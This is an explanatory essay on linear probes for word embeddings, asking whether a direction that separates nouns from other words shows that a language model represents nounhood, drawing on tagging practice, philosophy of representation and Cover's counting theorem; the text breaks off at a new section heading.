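# Linear directions in embedding spaces as evidence that a property is represented: the case of nouns

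## Word vectors, nouns and linear probes

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It assigns each word a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. To study what a model has learnt about language, researchers can take words whose grammatical class they already know, such as nouns and words that are not nouns, and look for a simple formula that distinguishes the two groups using only their vectors. Such formulas often work well, even when the model was trained without noun labels. Many researchers take this as evidence that the model represents the property of being a noun. Judging that inference requires knowing where the vectors and labels come from and what the formula does with them.

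### How words become vectors

A word's embedding is the vector that a model assigns to it. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when linguists such as Zellig Harris and John Firth observed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this "distributional hypothesis" with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near garlic, rice and salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy vegetable, because spinach and chard appear near the same words.

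Counting how often certain context words occur near a target word turns the idea into numbers. In the textbook's miniature example, the context words are *a*, *computer* and *pie*, and counting their occurrences within four words of the target gives *cherry* the vector (1, 0, 1) and *information* the vector (1, 1, 0). Real count vectors have one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, and most of the coordinates are zero. Word2vec, an algorithm that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, instead trains a small network to predict which words occur together. The resulting vectors are much shorter, typically a few hundred numbers, and a single coordinate no longer stands for anything one could count.

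Word vectors capture grammar the same way they capture meaning, through the words that appear nearby. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2016) point out in *Redefining part-of-speech classes with distributional semantic models* that an English article usually has a noun somewhere after it, and that adverbs tend to appear near verbs. Words of the same class therefore share some of their context, so an algorithm that learns from context should give them vectors with something in common.

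Word2vec embeddings are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. A word like *back* therefore has only one vector, even though it can be a noun (*the back of the building*), a verb (*back the bill*), an adjective or an adverb. Linguists distinguish between a word type (the dictionary form *back*) and a word occurrence (one appearance of it in a text), and a static embedding belongs to the type.

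Large language models also produce contextual embeddings, which depend on the sentence. Most of these models are transformers, a kind of network that first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's static vector in a table and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more by Jurafsky and Martin's count. In each block, a mechanism called attention computes, for every position, a weighted sum of information from other positions, giving more weight to positions that better match the current one. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The block adds both results to the position's existing vector, so the vector gradually accumulates information about its context.

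A hidden state is the contextual vector for one word position at one layer. A model with 12 blocks produces 12 hidden states for each position, in addition to the static vector at the bottom, and a researcher can look in any of them for evidence that the word is a noun. Many models process text from left to right, so a hidden state can reflect only the word itself and what came before it. In *hand me that book*, the word *that* precedes *book* and helps to mark it as a noun. In *book that flight*, the evidence that *book* is a verb comes after the word, so it cannot affect the word's hidden state. Models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides, do not have this limitation.

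### Scoring a word against a direction

A vector of *d* numbers fixes a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and it can equally well describe a direction in that space. To measure how far a word lies along a direction, one takes the dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. A linear classifier adds a constant *b* to this sum and looks at the sign:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

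Here x is the word's vector, and w is a list of weights that gives the direction. The probe classifies the word as a noun if the score is positive and as not a noun if it is negative. The constant b sets the threshold, since the score is positive exactly when the dot product of w and x exceeds −b.

Suppose an invented model has three coordinates, the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant −1. If *goat* has the vector (1.2, 0.3, 0.8), its dot product with the weights is 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.5 and its score is 1.5, so it counts as a noun. If *eat* has the vector (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), the dot product is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.3 and the score is −1.3, so it does not. If *bandwidth* has the vector (2.2, 2.3, 0.8), it is a long way from *goat*, but its score is also 1.5 because the differences between the two vectors cancel out in the sum. Differences at right angles to the weight vector don't change the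 score, so the classifier can put *goat* and *bandwidth* in the same class.

The points with a score of zero form the boundary between the classes. This boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. It is perpendicular to the weight vector, and changing the constant shifts it without turning it. Two finite sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane divides them without error.

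Real examples differ from the toy example only in size. On the forum LessWrong, MW and JB describe classifiers of this form for GPT-J, an open language model whose token vectors have 4,096 coordinates. Each classifier uses 4,096 weights and one constant to detect whether a token contains a particular letter. The direction rarely lines up with a single coordinate. When Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid predicted parts of speech from word vectors with 300 coordinates, they scored 0.22 using the single most useful coordinate and 0.98 using all 300, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

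### Where the noun labels come from

School grammar describes nouns as words for people, places and things. Linguists rely more on grammatical behaviour. English nouns can follow a determiner (*a goat*, *this bandwidth*), take a possessive and often form a plural. By these criteria, Jurafsky and Martin count *pacing* as a noun in *his pacing to and fro*, although it describes an action. The boundaries of the class are disputed, but experiments usually accept existing labels and treat a word as a noun if an annotator, or a program called a tagger, has marked it as one under some scheme.

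Two part-of-speech tagging schemes dominate the work on English. The Penn Treebank tag set has 45 tags, including those for punctuation, and four of them cover nouns: NN for singular and mass nouns (*llama*), NNS for plurals (*llamas*), and NNP and NNPS for singular and plural proper nouns (*IBM*, *Carolinas*). Universal Dependencies, which aims at consistent annotation across languages, has 17 tags. Its *NOUN* tag covers only common nouns, and proper nouns and pronouns have separate tags. Before measuring anything, an experimenter therefore has to decide whether to count proper nouns such as *Colorado* as nouns.

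The labels also contain mistakes. Human performance on English tagging is about 97%, so when a probe disagrees with the labels on a few words in a hundred, the labels may be wrong. Ambiguity is a bigger problem than these mistakes. In the *Wall Street Journal* texts of the Penn Treebank, only 14% of word types have more than one tag, but they make up 55% of all occurrences.

Researchers have handled words that can be more than one part of speech in different ways when working with static embeddings. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, kept the label of each occurrence and accepted that a classifier with a single vector for *back* must sometimes be wrong. Milička, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech*, trained on the proportion of each word form's occurrences that belong to each part of speech. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid attached the tag to each word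 before computing embeddings, so *love* the noun and *love* the verb received separate vectors. This made their task easier than it would be on raw text, because the tagger had already disambiguated the words.

### The noun test

A linear probe is a classifier of the kind described above, trained on the vectors of a finished model. The noun test is to train a linear probe to tell nouns from all other words, then measure its accuracy on words left out of its training data. Kutuzov and colleagues ran a similar test with sixteen tags instead of two classes, and their experiment illustrates each step.

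The training data came from the 10,000 most frequent words of the British National Corpus, a collection of about 98 million words that an automatic tagger had labelled. The more frequent words appeared in the training data several times. Without this weighting, classes such as conjunctions, which have few members but occur often, would have had little influence on the training.

Next the experimenter looks up the vector of each word and freezes the model so that later steps cannot change it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. Only the probe is trained, usually by logistic regression, which converts a score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The scores of 1.5 for *goat* and −1.3 for *eat* become probabilities of 0.82 and 0.21 of being a noun. Training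 adjusts the weights and the constant to make the correct labels of the training words as probable as possible. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

The probe then has to label words that were not in its training data. Kutuzov and colleagues reported F-scores, which combine precision (how many of the words given a label were labelled correctly) and recall (how many of the words that should have a label were given it). The probe scored 0.98 in cross-validation within the training set and 0.91 on 17,000 less frequent words. The second score is more informative because those words were new to the probe. The probe also scored 0.99 on a hand-annotated treebank, but many of the treebank's words had been in the training set.

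Information can leak from the training set to the test set even when they share no word forms. If *goat* is in the training set and *goats* in the test set, the probe may succeed only because the two vectors are nearly the same. Milička and colleagues guard against this by keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split. Their classifier is a small neural network, but the precaution applies equally to linear probes.

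The last step is to compare the probe's accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. If 60% of the test words are not nouns, always answering "not a noun" is right 60% of the time without using the vectors, so a probe with 65% accuracy is only slightly better. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) used a probe to predict from a network's vectors whether an English sentence was active or passive. The probe was right 92.8% of the time for a network trained to translate into French. For a network trained to reproduce its English input, it was right 82.7% of the time, slightly below the 82.8% baseline of always answering "active".

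Taggers have a stricter baseline with a similar name, which gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data and reaches about 92% on English. A tagger that uses the rest of the sentence should beat this score, but it is roughly the best a probe on static vectors can do, because such a probe must give every occurrence of a word the same answer. Köhn therefore uses it as an approximate upper bound. In a noun test on entirely new words, the majority baseline applies instead, because those words have no tags in the training data.

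The choice of labels also affects the result. Kutuzov and colleagues' probe mislabelled about a tenth of the 17,000 words. Leaving aside foreign words and typing errors, it made 1,558 mistakes, 438 of which confused proper nouns with common nouns. A noun test that puts both in one class would not count these as errors. Most of the other errors involving nouns were confusions with adjectives, often in words such as *starboard* that regularly come before another noun.

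### Early probing work and its appeal

Linear probes were in use before they had that name. *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings* (2013) used logistic regression on the embeddings of single words to detect properties such as sentiment and plurality, holding back a quarter of the data for testing. Two years later Köhn applied linear classifiers to embeddings from several algorithms in seven languages, and found that part of speech was among the properties they recovered best. Accuracy for one common type of embedding was 94.4%, and he described the parts of speech as "mostly linearly separable", using the term more loosely than its strict definition allows. Köhn also proved that a linear classifier of this kind assigns each class a single convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The proof holds for any data, so only the accuracy is evidence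 about the embeddings. A convex region also need not be compact, since in a two-class noun test each region is everything on one side of the hyperplane.

In 2016 researchers applied the method inside neural networks. Shi and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the hidden states of two-layer translation systems and predicted part of speech more accurately from the lower layer than from the upper one. Alain and Bengio, who gave probes their name, studied image networks. In a network with dozens of layers, the error of probes that predicted the image's category fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on how these models work internally, still lists probing among the field's core approaches.

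The results are attractive because they bear on a question raised in the survey, whether models succeed through linguistic abstraction or through surface statistics. The noun category is an abstraction over thousands of words that have little else in common. When Kutuzov and colleagues clustered their embeddings without labels, the groups followed meaning more than grammar. The probe found the grammatical pattern because it was trained on grammatical labels.

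Alain and Bengio give a reason to be interested in linear probes in particular. Processing an input through more layers cannot add information about it, but can make the information easier to use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as the raw code of the image file. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. Similarly, the spelling of a familiar word is enough to find its part of speech in a dictionary, so a vector that identifies the word should contain that information in some form. It is more interesting that a weighted sum can extract it. The layers of a network also compute weighted sums of the vectors they receive, so a property in this form would be easy for the next layer to use. From the ten-point gain over the majority baseline, Shi and colleagues concluded that their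 translation system stores the difference between active and passive in an easily accessible way. Their evidence for this claim about the system is the accuracy of a classifier that they trained themselves.

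## The inference and what "represents" means in it

Shi and colleagues drew a conclusion about a translation system from a probe's accuracy, and many probing studies make the same kind of inference. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the usual rule that when a classifier can predict a property accurately from a model's vectors, researchers conclude that the model has learnt something about that property. Neuroscientists have a similar rule, which Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the "decoder's dictum". It says that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein think the dictum is false. Whether the inference also fails for nouns in word vectors depends on the steps between the probe's accuracy and the conclusion, and on what "represents"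 means.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows:

1. In the sample, a direction in the embedding space separates nouns from other words.
2. The separation holds for words outside the sample.
3. The learned vectors supply the separation, and the probe does not.
4. The separation tracks nounhood and not something that merely goes with it.
5. The model's later computation depends on it.

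Conclusion: the model represents nounhood.

A researcher who can defend only some of the premises can still draw a weaker conclusion. The first premise alone is a fact about a finite list of vectors. If a hyperplane divides 2,000 nouns from 3,000 other words without error, the two sets are linearly separable, but this doesn't show whether the hyperplane would classify other words correctly. If the separation also holds outside the sample, nounhood is linearly available, meaning that some linear predictor does better than a constant guess over a whole distribution of words, which is enough for someone who only wants to build a tagger.

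The third premise concerns the model's training. A probe with thousands of weights may have memorised words, and even random vectors may keep words far enough apart for a probe to succeed. If neither possibility explains the accuracy, training gave the vectors a structure that lines up with noun labels. That structure could still reflect another property, such as concreteness. Nouns name visible things more often than verbs do, so a direction for concreteness would predict noun labels fairly well. Once researchers have excluded such correlates, they can conclude that the vectors encode nounhood, though the model may never use that information. Only the fifth premise connects the direction to what the model does.

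Evidence can also come in a different order. An experimenter may find that shifting vectors along a direction changes the model's output before anyone knows what the direction tracks. This would show that the model uses something, which might turn out to be concreteness.

### Model, location, feature and dataset

The argument does not specify which vectors and words it concerns, or which definition of a noun it uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on such choices. GloVe, a set of static embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one test of word analogies but less than 30% on a larger one. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy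 rose to 99%.

The survey therefore proposes a definition with parameters that a researcher must specify before the claim can be true or false. These are a model M, a location l inside it, a distribution D over inputs x, and a feature. A feature consists of a set of possible labels, the correct label y(x) for each input, a loss ℓ that measures how bad a prediction is, and a tolerance ε ≥ 0. The vector at l for input x is written emb(x). The definition has two parts.

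*Formation.* The feature has a linear representation at l in M over D if and only if there are weights W and a constant b for which the average loss over D stays within the tolerance:

E[ℓ(W·emb(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

An intervention I is a specified rule for altering the vector emb(x). The model *causally uses* a linear representation of this kind over D if replacing emb(x) with I(emb(x)) produces the corresponding counterfactual change in the model's output.

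For nouns, M could be GPT-2, an early open language model, and l the hidden state after its sixth block. The correct label could be 1 when Universal Dependencies tags an occurrence as a common or proper noun and 0 otherwise. The loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, with ε set to 0.05 and the occurrences drawn from newspaper text. The formation claim is then that some linear probe on these hidden states correctly labels at least 95% of word occurrences in newspapers. To test the use claim, an experimenter could push the hidden state of *duck* in *I saw her duck* across the probe's boundary, from noun to verb. If the model uses the representation, *under* should become more probable as the next word and *swimming* less probable.

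Changing any of these choices changes the claim. A result for GPT-2's sixth block does not show whether its static embeddings represent nounhood, and a result for newspapers may not hold for recipes. If 60% of the occurrences are not nouns, a probe with all its weights at zero can match the majority baseline's average loss of 0.4. With the tolerance ε at 0.4, every model would therefore count as representing nounhood, including one whose vectors are all identical.

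The formation claim requires only that suitable weights exist and, despite its name, is not about how the representation formed. An untrained network could therefore satisfy it, and so could a model whose vectors track concreteness closely enough to predict the labels. The claim covers the separation and its extension to new words, but not the third and fourth premises.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to fill part of the gap. They also start from a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads a property from a network's internal state, but they call the property "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the network's input.

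Taken literally, this condition excludes every linear direction in a table of static embeddings. A language model receives each word as a long list with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. Looking up the embedding multiplies this list by the table, which is a linear operation, and the probe then takes a weighted sum of the result. The noun score is therefore a linear function of the input, with one weight for each word in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues anticipate this problem when the input has far more coordinates than the internal state, and they suggest comparing the network with a random function of the same input. If no probe on the random vectors can reproduce the score, the network has probably transformed its input in a way that the probe could not have done alone.

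### Carrying information

Even when a claim is fully specified, the word "represents" still needs explaining. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish an engineering sense from a philosophical one. Engineers call almost any internal encoding of data a representation if a model can operate on it. Philosophers of mind usually also want to know what makes the encoding stand for one thing rather than another.

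The least demanding account says that a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this precise with mutual information. Let Z be the noun label and h the vector. Then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector and H(Z | h) the average uncertainty afterwards. A probe gives a lower bound on this quantity because its expected cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, cannot be smaller than H(Z | h). If 40% of words are nouns, H(Z) is 0.97 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.30 bits on new words then shows that the vectors carry at least 0.67 bits about nounhood.

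This makes information easy to test for, but also very easy to find. A vector that identifies a word carries information about everything that depends on the word's identity, including how many letters it has and whether it rhymes with *boat*. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available where it was printed, though nobody would say that it represents the ink. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the noun label carries as much information about the vector as the vector does about the label, whereas representation normally runs in one direction.

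Neuroscientists narrow the account with further criteria, which *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) briefly defines. A response is sensitive to a feature if it changes when the feature does. It represents the feature specifically with respect to a second feature if it still changes with the first when the second is held fixed, and it is invariant to the second if changing only the second has no effect on it. For nouns, specificity would require the score to distinguish nouns from verbs that are equally concrete and common, which is the fourth premise in different terms. The paper also lists functionality, which is a causal effect on behaviour. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, have since proposed a common framework for such criteria because researchers use the terms and measures inconsistently.

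### Being used

Information can be present in a vector without affecting the network's output. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal state has two parts. The first part encodes the property, but later layers use only the second. A probe on the whole state would predict the property perfectly, yet deleting the property from the state would not change the output.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that something similar happens in the brain. As they reconstruct it, the decoder's dictum assumes that a linear classifier approximates how the brain reads its own signals, so whatever the classifier can read must be available to the brain. They reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" and will exploit any difference between two conditions. For example, most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual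 cortex. Yet a classifier decoding motion from brain scans was right 86% of the time in the primary visual cortex and only 65% in V5/MT+, so ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would get their roles backwards.

Part of this problem comes from the scanner, whose measurements are coarser than the structures that carry the signal. A probe on a language model doesn't have this limitation, since it receives exactly the numbers that the next layer receives. But it is trained only to find the weighted sum that best predicts the labels, so it can still find one that the model itself doesn't compute.

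Harding therefore adds a second criterion, that the system uses the information to perform its task. To test this, the experimenter alters a vector so that the predictions of successful probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If a probe gave a word a 95% probability of being a noun and now gives it 50%, the uncertainty has risen from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. If the system's output then gets worse in the way one would expect from losing that information, the system used it. Suppose a model continuing *the man with the children* gives *is* a probability of 99% and *are* 1%. If it used information about singular and plural, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. A switch from *is* to *was* would not count as evidence, even if the model's score fell.

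The test needs several probes because no one knows how the later layers read the property. Harding treats each successful probe as a stand-in for one way they might read it. An alteration that makes one probe fail could leave the information usable by another probe, and perhaps by the model.

Yetman's account also centres on use. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman means these conditions to be jointly sufficient but does not claim that they are necessary. For a noun direction, the relevant behaviour might be continuing *the goat* with a verb, or choosing *many* rather than *very* before *goats*. "Robust" means that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances,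 so an effect in a single sentence template would not be enough.

### Being able to be wrong

A representation can be wrong, as when a map shows a street that does not exist or a thought is false. Many philosophers think this possibility of error separates representation from correlation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, no state could misrepresent anything.

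Jerry Fodor called a related difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren explain it with a brain state that dogs usually cause but that a horse in poor light sometimes causes too. The same correlations would hold whether the state represents dogs and is wrong about the horse, or represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is never wrong. Similarly, whenever a noun direction gives a verb a high score, it may represent nouns and be wrong about that word, or it may have correctly marked a word that people usually use as a noun.

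Teleosemantic theories explain representation in terms of function. In Ruth Millikan's version, a state represents what evolution gave it the function of responding to, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. Language models did not evolve, but Nicholas Shea allows that functions can also come from learning. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a kind of selection, so a model's internal states can acquire functions and perform them badly.

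For nouns, this means that whether a direction can be wrong depends on how the model uses it. A language model never receives noun labels in training, so its noun direction can have the function of marking nouns only if marking them helped the model predict words and training preserved the direction for that reason. A direction that exists by chance, or as a by-product of tracking concreteness, would not have that function and so could not be wrong about a noun.

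Harding includes the possibility of misrepresentation as a third criterion, mainly because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. Yetman leaves it out. A map that shows only Toronto's highways correctly and gets everything else wrong still works for a driver who stays on the highways, and someone who holds a correct map upside down will go the wrong way. So neither accuracy nor inaccuracy explains behaviour without an account of how the system uses the representation. This is a good reason not to equate misrepresentation with failure, but a weaker reason for dropping the criterion altogether, since the highway example depends on most of the map being wrong.

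Scientific practice doesn't settle the dispute. Favela and Machery, in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences"*, report that the researchers they surveyed were unwilling to say that a brain was misrepresenting something. They take this as evidence that the researchers confuse representations with natural signs such as smoke. This unwillingness could equally mean that the researchers have a concept of representation that doesn't involve error.

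### The case for stopping at decodability

On a deflationary view, "represents" need only mean that a simple decoder can read the property. Some neuroscientists define the term this way. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kriegeskorte and Kievit, who say a brain region explicitly represents a property if one can read the property from a linear combination of its neurons' activities. On this view, the formation claim is already a claim about representation, so the argument can stop after the second premise.

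This definition is useful partly because it is testable. Researchers who disagree about the nature of the mind can still agree on a probe's error rate. The definition also reflects a real difference between containing information and having it in a usable form. The retina already contains all the information that vision can act on, and the visual system puts it into a form that other parts of the brain can read. Finding a property in linearly readable form therefore tells a researcher more than finding that it is present in some form, much as Alain and Bengio's picture of a lion is more useful than its file code.

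A definition based on use also has awkward consequences. If a model carries noun information that it never uses, and an engineer adds a layer that does use it, the vectors begin to represent nounhood at that moment, although their values have not changed. It seems more natural to say that they represented it all along, as a map in a drawer still shows the streets. Yetman similarly objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to one particular task, whereas a map of Toronto should help to explain a walk between any two points in the city.

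However, the map in the drawer supports the deflationary view less than it seems to. The map shows the streets because a mapmaker drew it for people who read maps, so it has a purpose even when nobody uses it. A direction that a probe finds may have no such history. The visual motion results are a further difficulty for the view, because they show that the area from which a property is easiest to read need not be the one that specialises in it.

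The deflationary definition works best when no further claim depends on the word "represents". An engineer can say that GPT-2 represents nounhood, mean that a probe succeeds, and build a tagger. But explaining a model's behaviour by what it represents requires more than a successful probe. Saying that a model produced *is* because it represented the subject as singular implies that it would have produced something else otherwise, and a probe's accuracy gives no evidence for this. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports finding information about a statement's coherence inside a language model before the model gave its answer, but leaves it to interventions to show whether that information helps to cause the answer.

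### "The old man the boats"

Most readers at first misread the sentence *The old man the boats*. They take *old* as an adjective and *man* as a noun, then reach the end without finding a verb. In the grammatical reading, *the old* means old people and *man* is a verb meaning to crew.

A static embedding cannot misrepresent this occurrence of *man*, because it has only one vector for the word, shared by all its occurrences. A probe that scores that vector as a noun is correct about how people usually use the word, and the experimenter would be making a mistake by applying the score to this sentence.

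Suppose a probe applied to the hidden state at *man* gives a 90% probability that the word is a noun. On the information account, this tells us very little, because mutual information is a property of the vectors across many inputs, and one odd sentence hardly changes how much information the direction carries about nounhood. The other accounts depend on how the later layers use the vector. The later layers may treat the word as a noun, which would mean the model has misparsed the sentence as the reader did. They may treat it as a verb, using information that the probe did not pick up. Or they may not use the probe's direction at all.

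Whether this error counts as misrepresentation also depends on the kind of model. A model that reads from left to right computes this hidden state from *The old man* alone, and given only those words, a noun is the reasonable guess. Harding notes that philosophers disagree about such cases, in which the system works properly but its circumstances lead it to the wrong answer, and that some refuse to call them misrepresentation. BERT also has access to *the boats*, so the same error is easier to call misrepresentation in BERT.

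The model's next-word predictions provide a first test. If a left-to-right model treated *man* as a noun, it should assign a high probability to *was* or *said* as the next word and a low probability to *the*. This would show that the model had misparsed the sentence, but not that the probe's direction was involved, because the model could have encoded the noun reading elsewhere in the vector.

To connect the two, an experimenter can change the vector along the probe's direction and nowhere else. The sentence *They man the boats* supplies a hidden state s in which *man* is plainly a verb. Let h be the hidden state in the misleading sentence and u a vector of length one along the probe's direction. The altered state is

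h′ = h + (u·s − u·h)u

which gives *man* the position along u that it has as a verb and leaves every component at right angles to u alone. Harding would call this a correction if it brought the predictions of all the successful probes closer to the truth without disturbing probes for other properties. Closeness here means a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case is −log₂ of the probability that a probe gives to the right answer. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the divergence falls from 3.3 bits to 0.3.

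If the later layers treated *man* as a noun because of its position along u, the correction should make *the* more probable as the next word and *was* less probable, while random shifts of the same size should not. If both predictions hold, the original vector misrepresented the word by Harding's criterion. If the probe's answer changes but the model's predictions do not, there is no evidence that the model used this direction to treat *man* as a noun. The model might still use the direction, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, and an effective intervention would then have to change more than one of them.

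Even if the shift corrects the model's error, it may have changed how the model interprets the meaning of *man* rather than its grammatical class, because the noun names a person and the verb names an action. *The old walk the dogs* would separate these two possibilities better. It can be misread in the same way, but *walk* names much the same action as a noun and as a verb.

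## When a separating direction exists by chance

The inference from probes begins with a direction that separates nouns from other words in a sample. Such a direction can exist even when the vectors contain nothing about grammar. One example is the one-hot vector, a list of a single 1 and many 0s that encodes each word in a language model's input. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word has its own axis. A direction with a weight of 1 on every noun's axis and −1 on every other axis gives each noun a score of 1 and every other word a score of −1. The same method separates words with an even number of letters from words with an odd number, or words for which a coin landed heads from the rest. The vocabulary can be divided into two labelled classes in 2^10,000 ways, and one-hot vectors make all of them separable.

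The method fails on new words. If *goat* is missing from the training data, every training word has a 0 on the *goat* axis, so a probe whose weights start at zero never changes its weight for *goat*. The score of *goat*, like that of every other new word, is therefore the constant b. The probe gives all new words the same label, so it can do no better on them than the majority baseline.

### Convex hulls and exclusive-or

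The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points in a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet.

This follows because the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores. If every noun scores above zero and every other word scores below zero, then every point in the nouns' hull scores above zero and every point in the other hull scores below it, so the hulls cannot share a point. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, the hyperplane that crosses the midpoint of the shortest line segment between them at right angles separates the two sets.

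Separation can fail with only four points. The exclusive-or function, for example, labels the corners of a square, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with 1 if exactly one coordinate is 1 and 0 otherwise. The convex hull of each class is a diagonal of the square, and the diagonals cross at (0.5, 0.5), so no straight line separates the classes.

### Counting the separable labellings

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, used a counting theorem to determine how often separation fails. The theorem is now usually named after him, although others had proved versions of it earlier. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation.

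Take N points in d dimensions, and for now consider only hyperplanes through the origin. Assume the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Let C(N, d) be the number of labellings that such a hyperplane can separate, and add one more point. If some hyperplane that separates a given labelling of the old points passes through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two separable labellings of all N + 1 points. If none does, the new point can be on only one side, so the old labelling extends to one.

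The new total is therefore C(N, d) plus the number of old labellings with a separating hyperplane through the new point. Forcing a hyperplane through that point removes one degree of freedom. It amounts to projecting the old points into a space with one dimension fewer, so the extra number is C(N, d − 1):

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

A single point can have either label, so C(1, d) = 2. In zero dimensions there are no hyperplanes, so C(N, 0) = 0. The recursion works like Pascal's triangle, in which each entry is the sum of two entries above it, and its solution is a sum of binomial coefficients:

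C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

A linear probe also has a constant, so its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. Giving every vector an extra coordinate that is always 1 turns the constant into one more weight, so the formula applies with d + 1 in place of d. For four points in a plane, no three of them on a line, it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings are exclusive-or and the same labelling with the classes swapped.

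The hidden states of BERT's smaller version have 768 coordinates, so a linear probe on them has 769 weights, counting the constant. Such a probe can separate every labelling of up to 769 points in general position. For a larger sample of N points, the share of labellings it can separate equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most 768 heads. With 1,538 points there are 1,537 tosses, and at most 768 heads is as likely as at least 769, so the probe can separate half of all labellings. Cover describes this as a capacity of two points per weight.

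The theorem also applies to new words. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training points put it in different classes. By the argument above, this happens exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point. If all separable labellings are equally likely, the probability that the point is ambiguous is C(N, 768)/C(N, 769).

| Words in the sample | Share of labellings that are separable | Chance that a new word is ambiguous |
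|---|---|---|
| 500 | all | 100% |
| 1,400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,538 | 50% | 96% |
| 1,700 | under 0.01% | 82% |
| 5,000 | practically none | 18% |

Anyone who runs a noun test on a few hundred words with 768-dimensional vectors can therefore expect to find a separating direction before looking at the data, so finding one is no evidence about nouns. Separability does not determine the label of any new word either, because some separating hyperplanes will put the word on the noun side and others will not. If the probe labels most new words correctly, that is evidence, because the theorem does not guarantee it. Cover's probability of ambiguity is an average over arbitrary labellings, and it leaves out two things that help in practice. Points of one class may lie close together, and training tends to put the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between classes.

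A separating direction is easy to find in many experiments on large language models. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPTOR* that the number of coordinates can match or exceed the number of labelled examples. They tested six datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier separated the training examples without error in 152 of the 168 cases. In one hate speech dataset, they could separate the training examples at 26 of the 28 layers, but their probe reached only 74–79% accuracy on held-out examples at the best layer of each of six models.

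Separable data also cause a problem in training. If a hyperplane makes no errors, doubling all the weights and the constant doesn't move it but makes every correct label more probable. Logistic regression then has no best solution, and the weights can grow without limit. Gao and colleagues add a penalty for large weights and choose its strength using separate validation examples.

### How word vectors differ from the theorem's points

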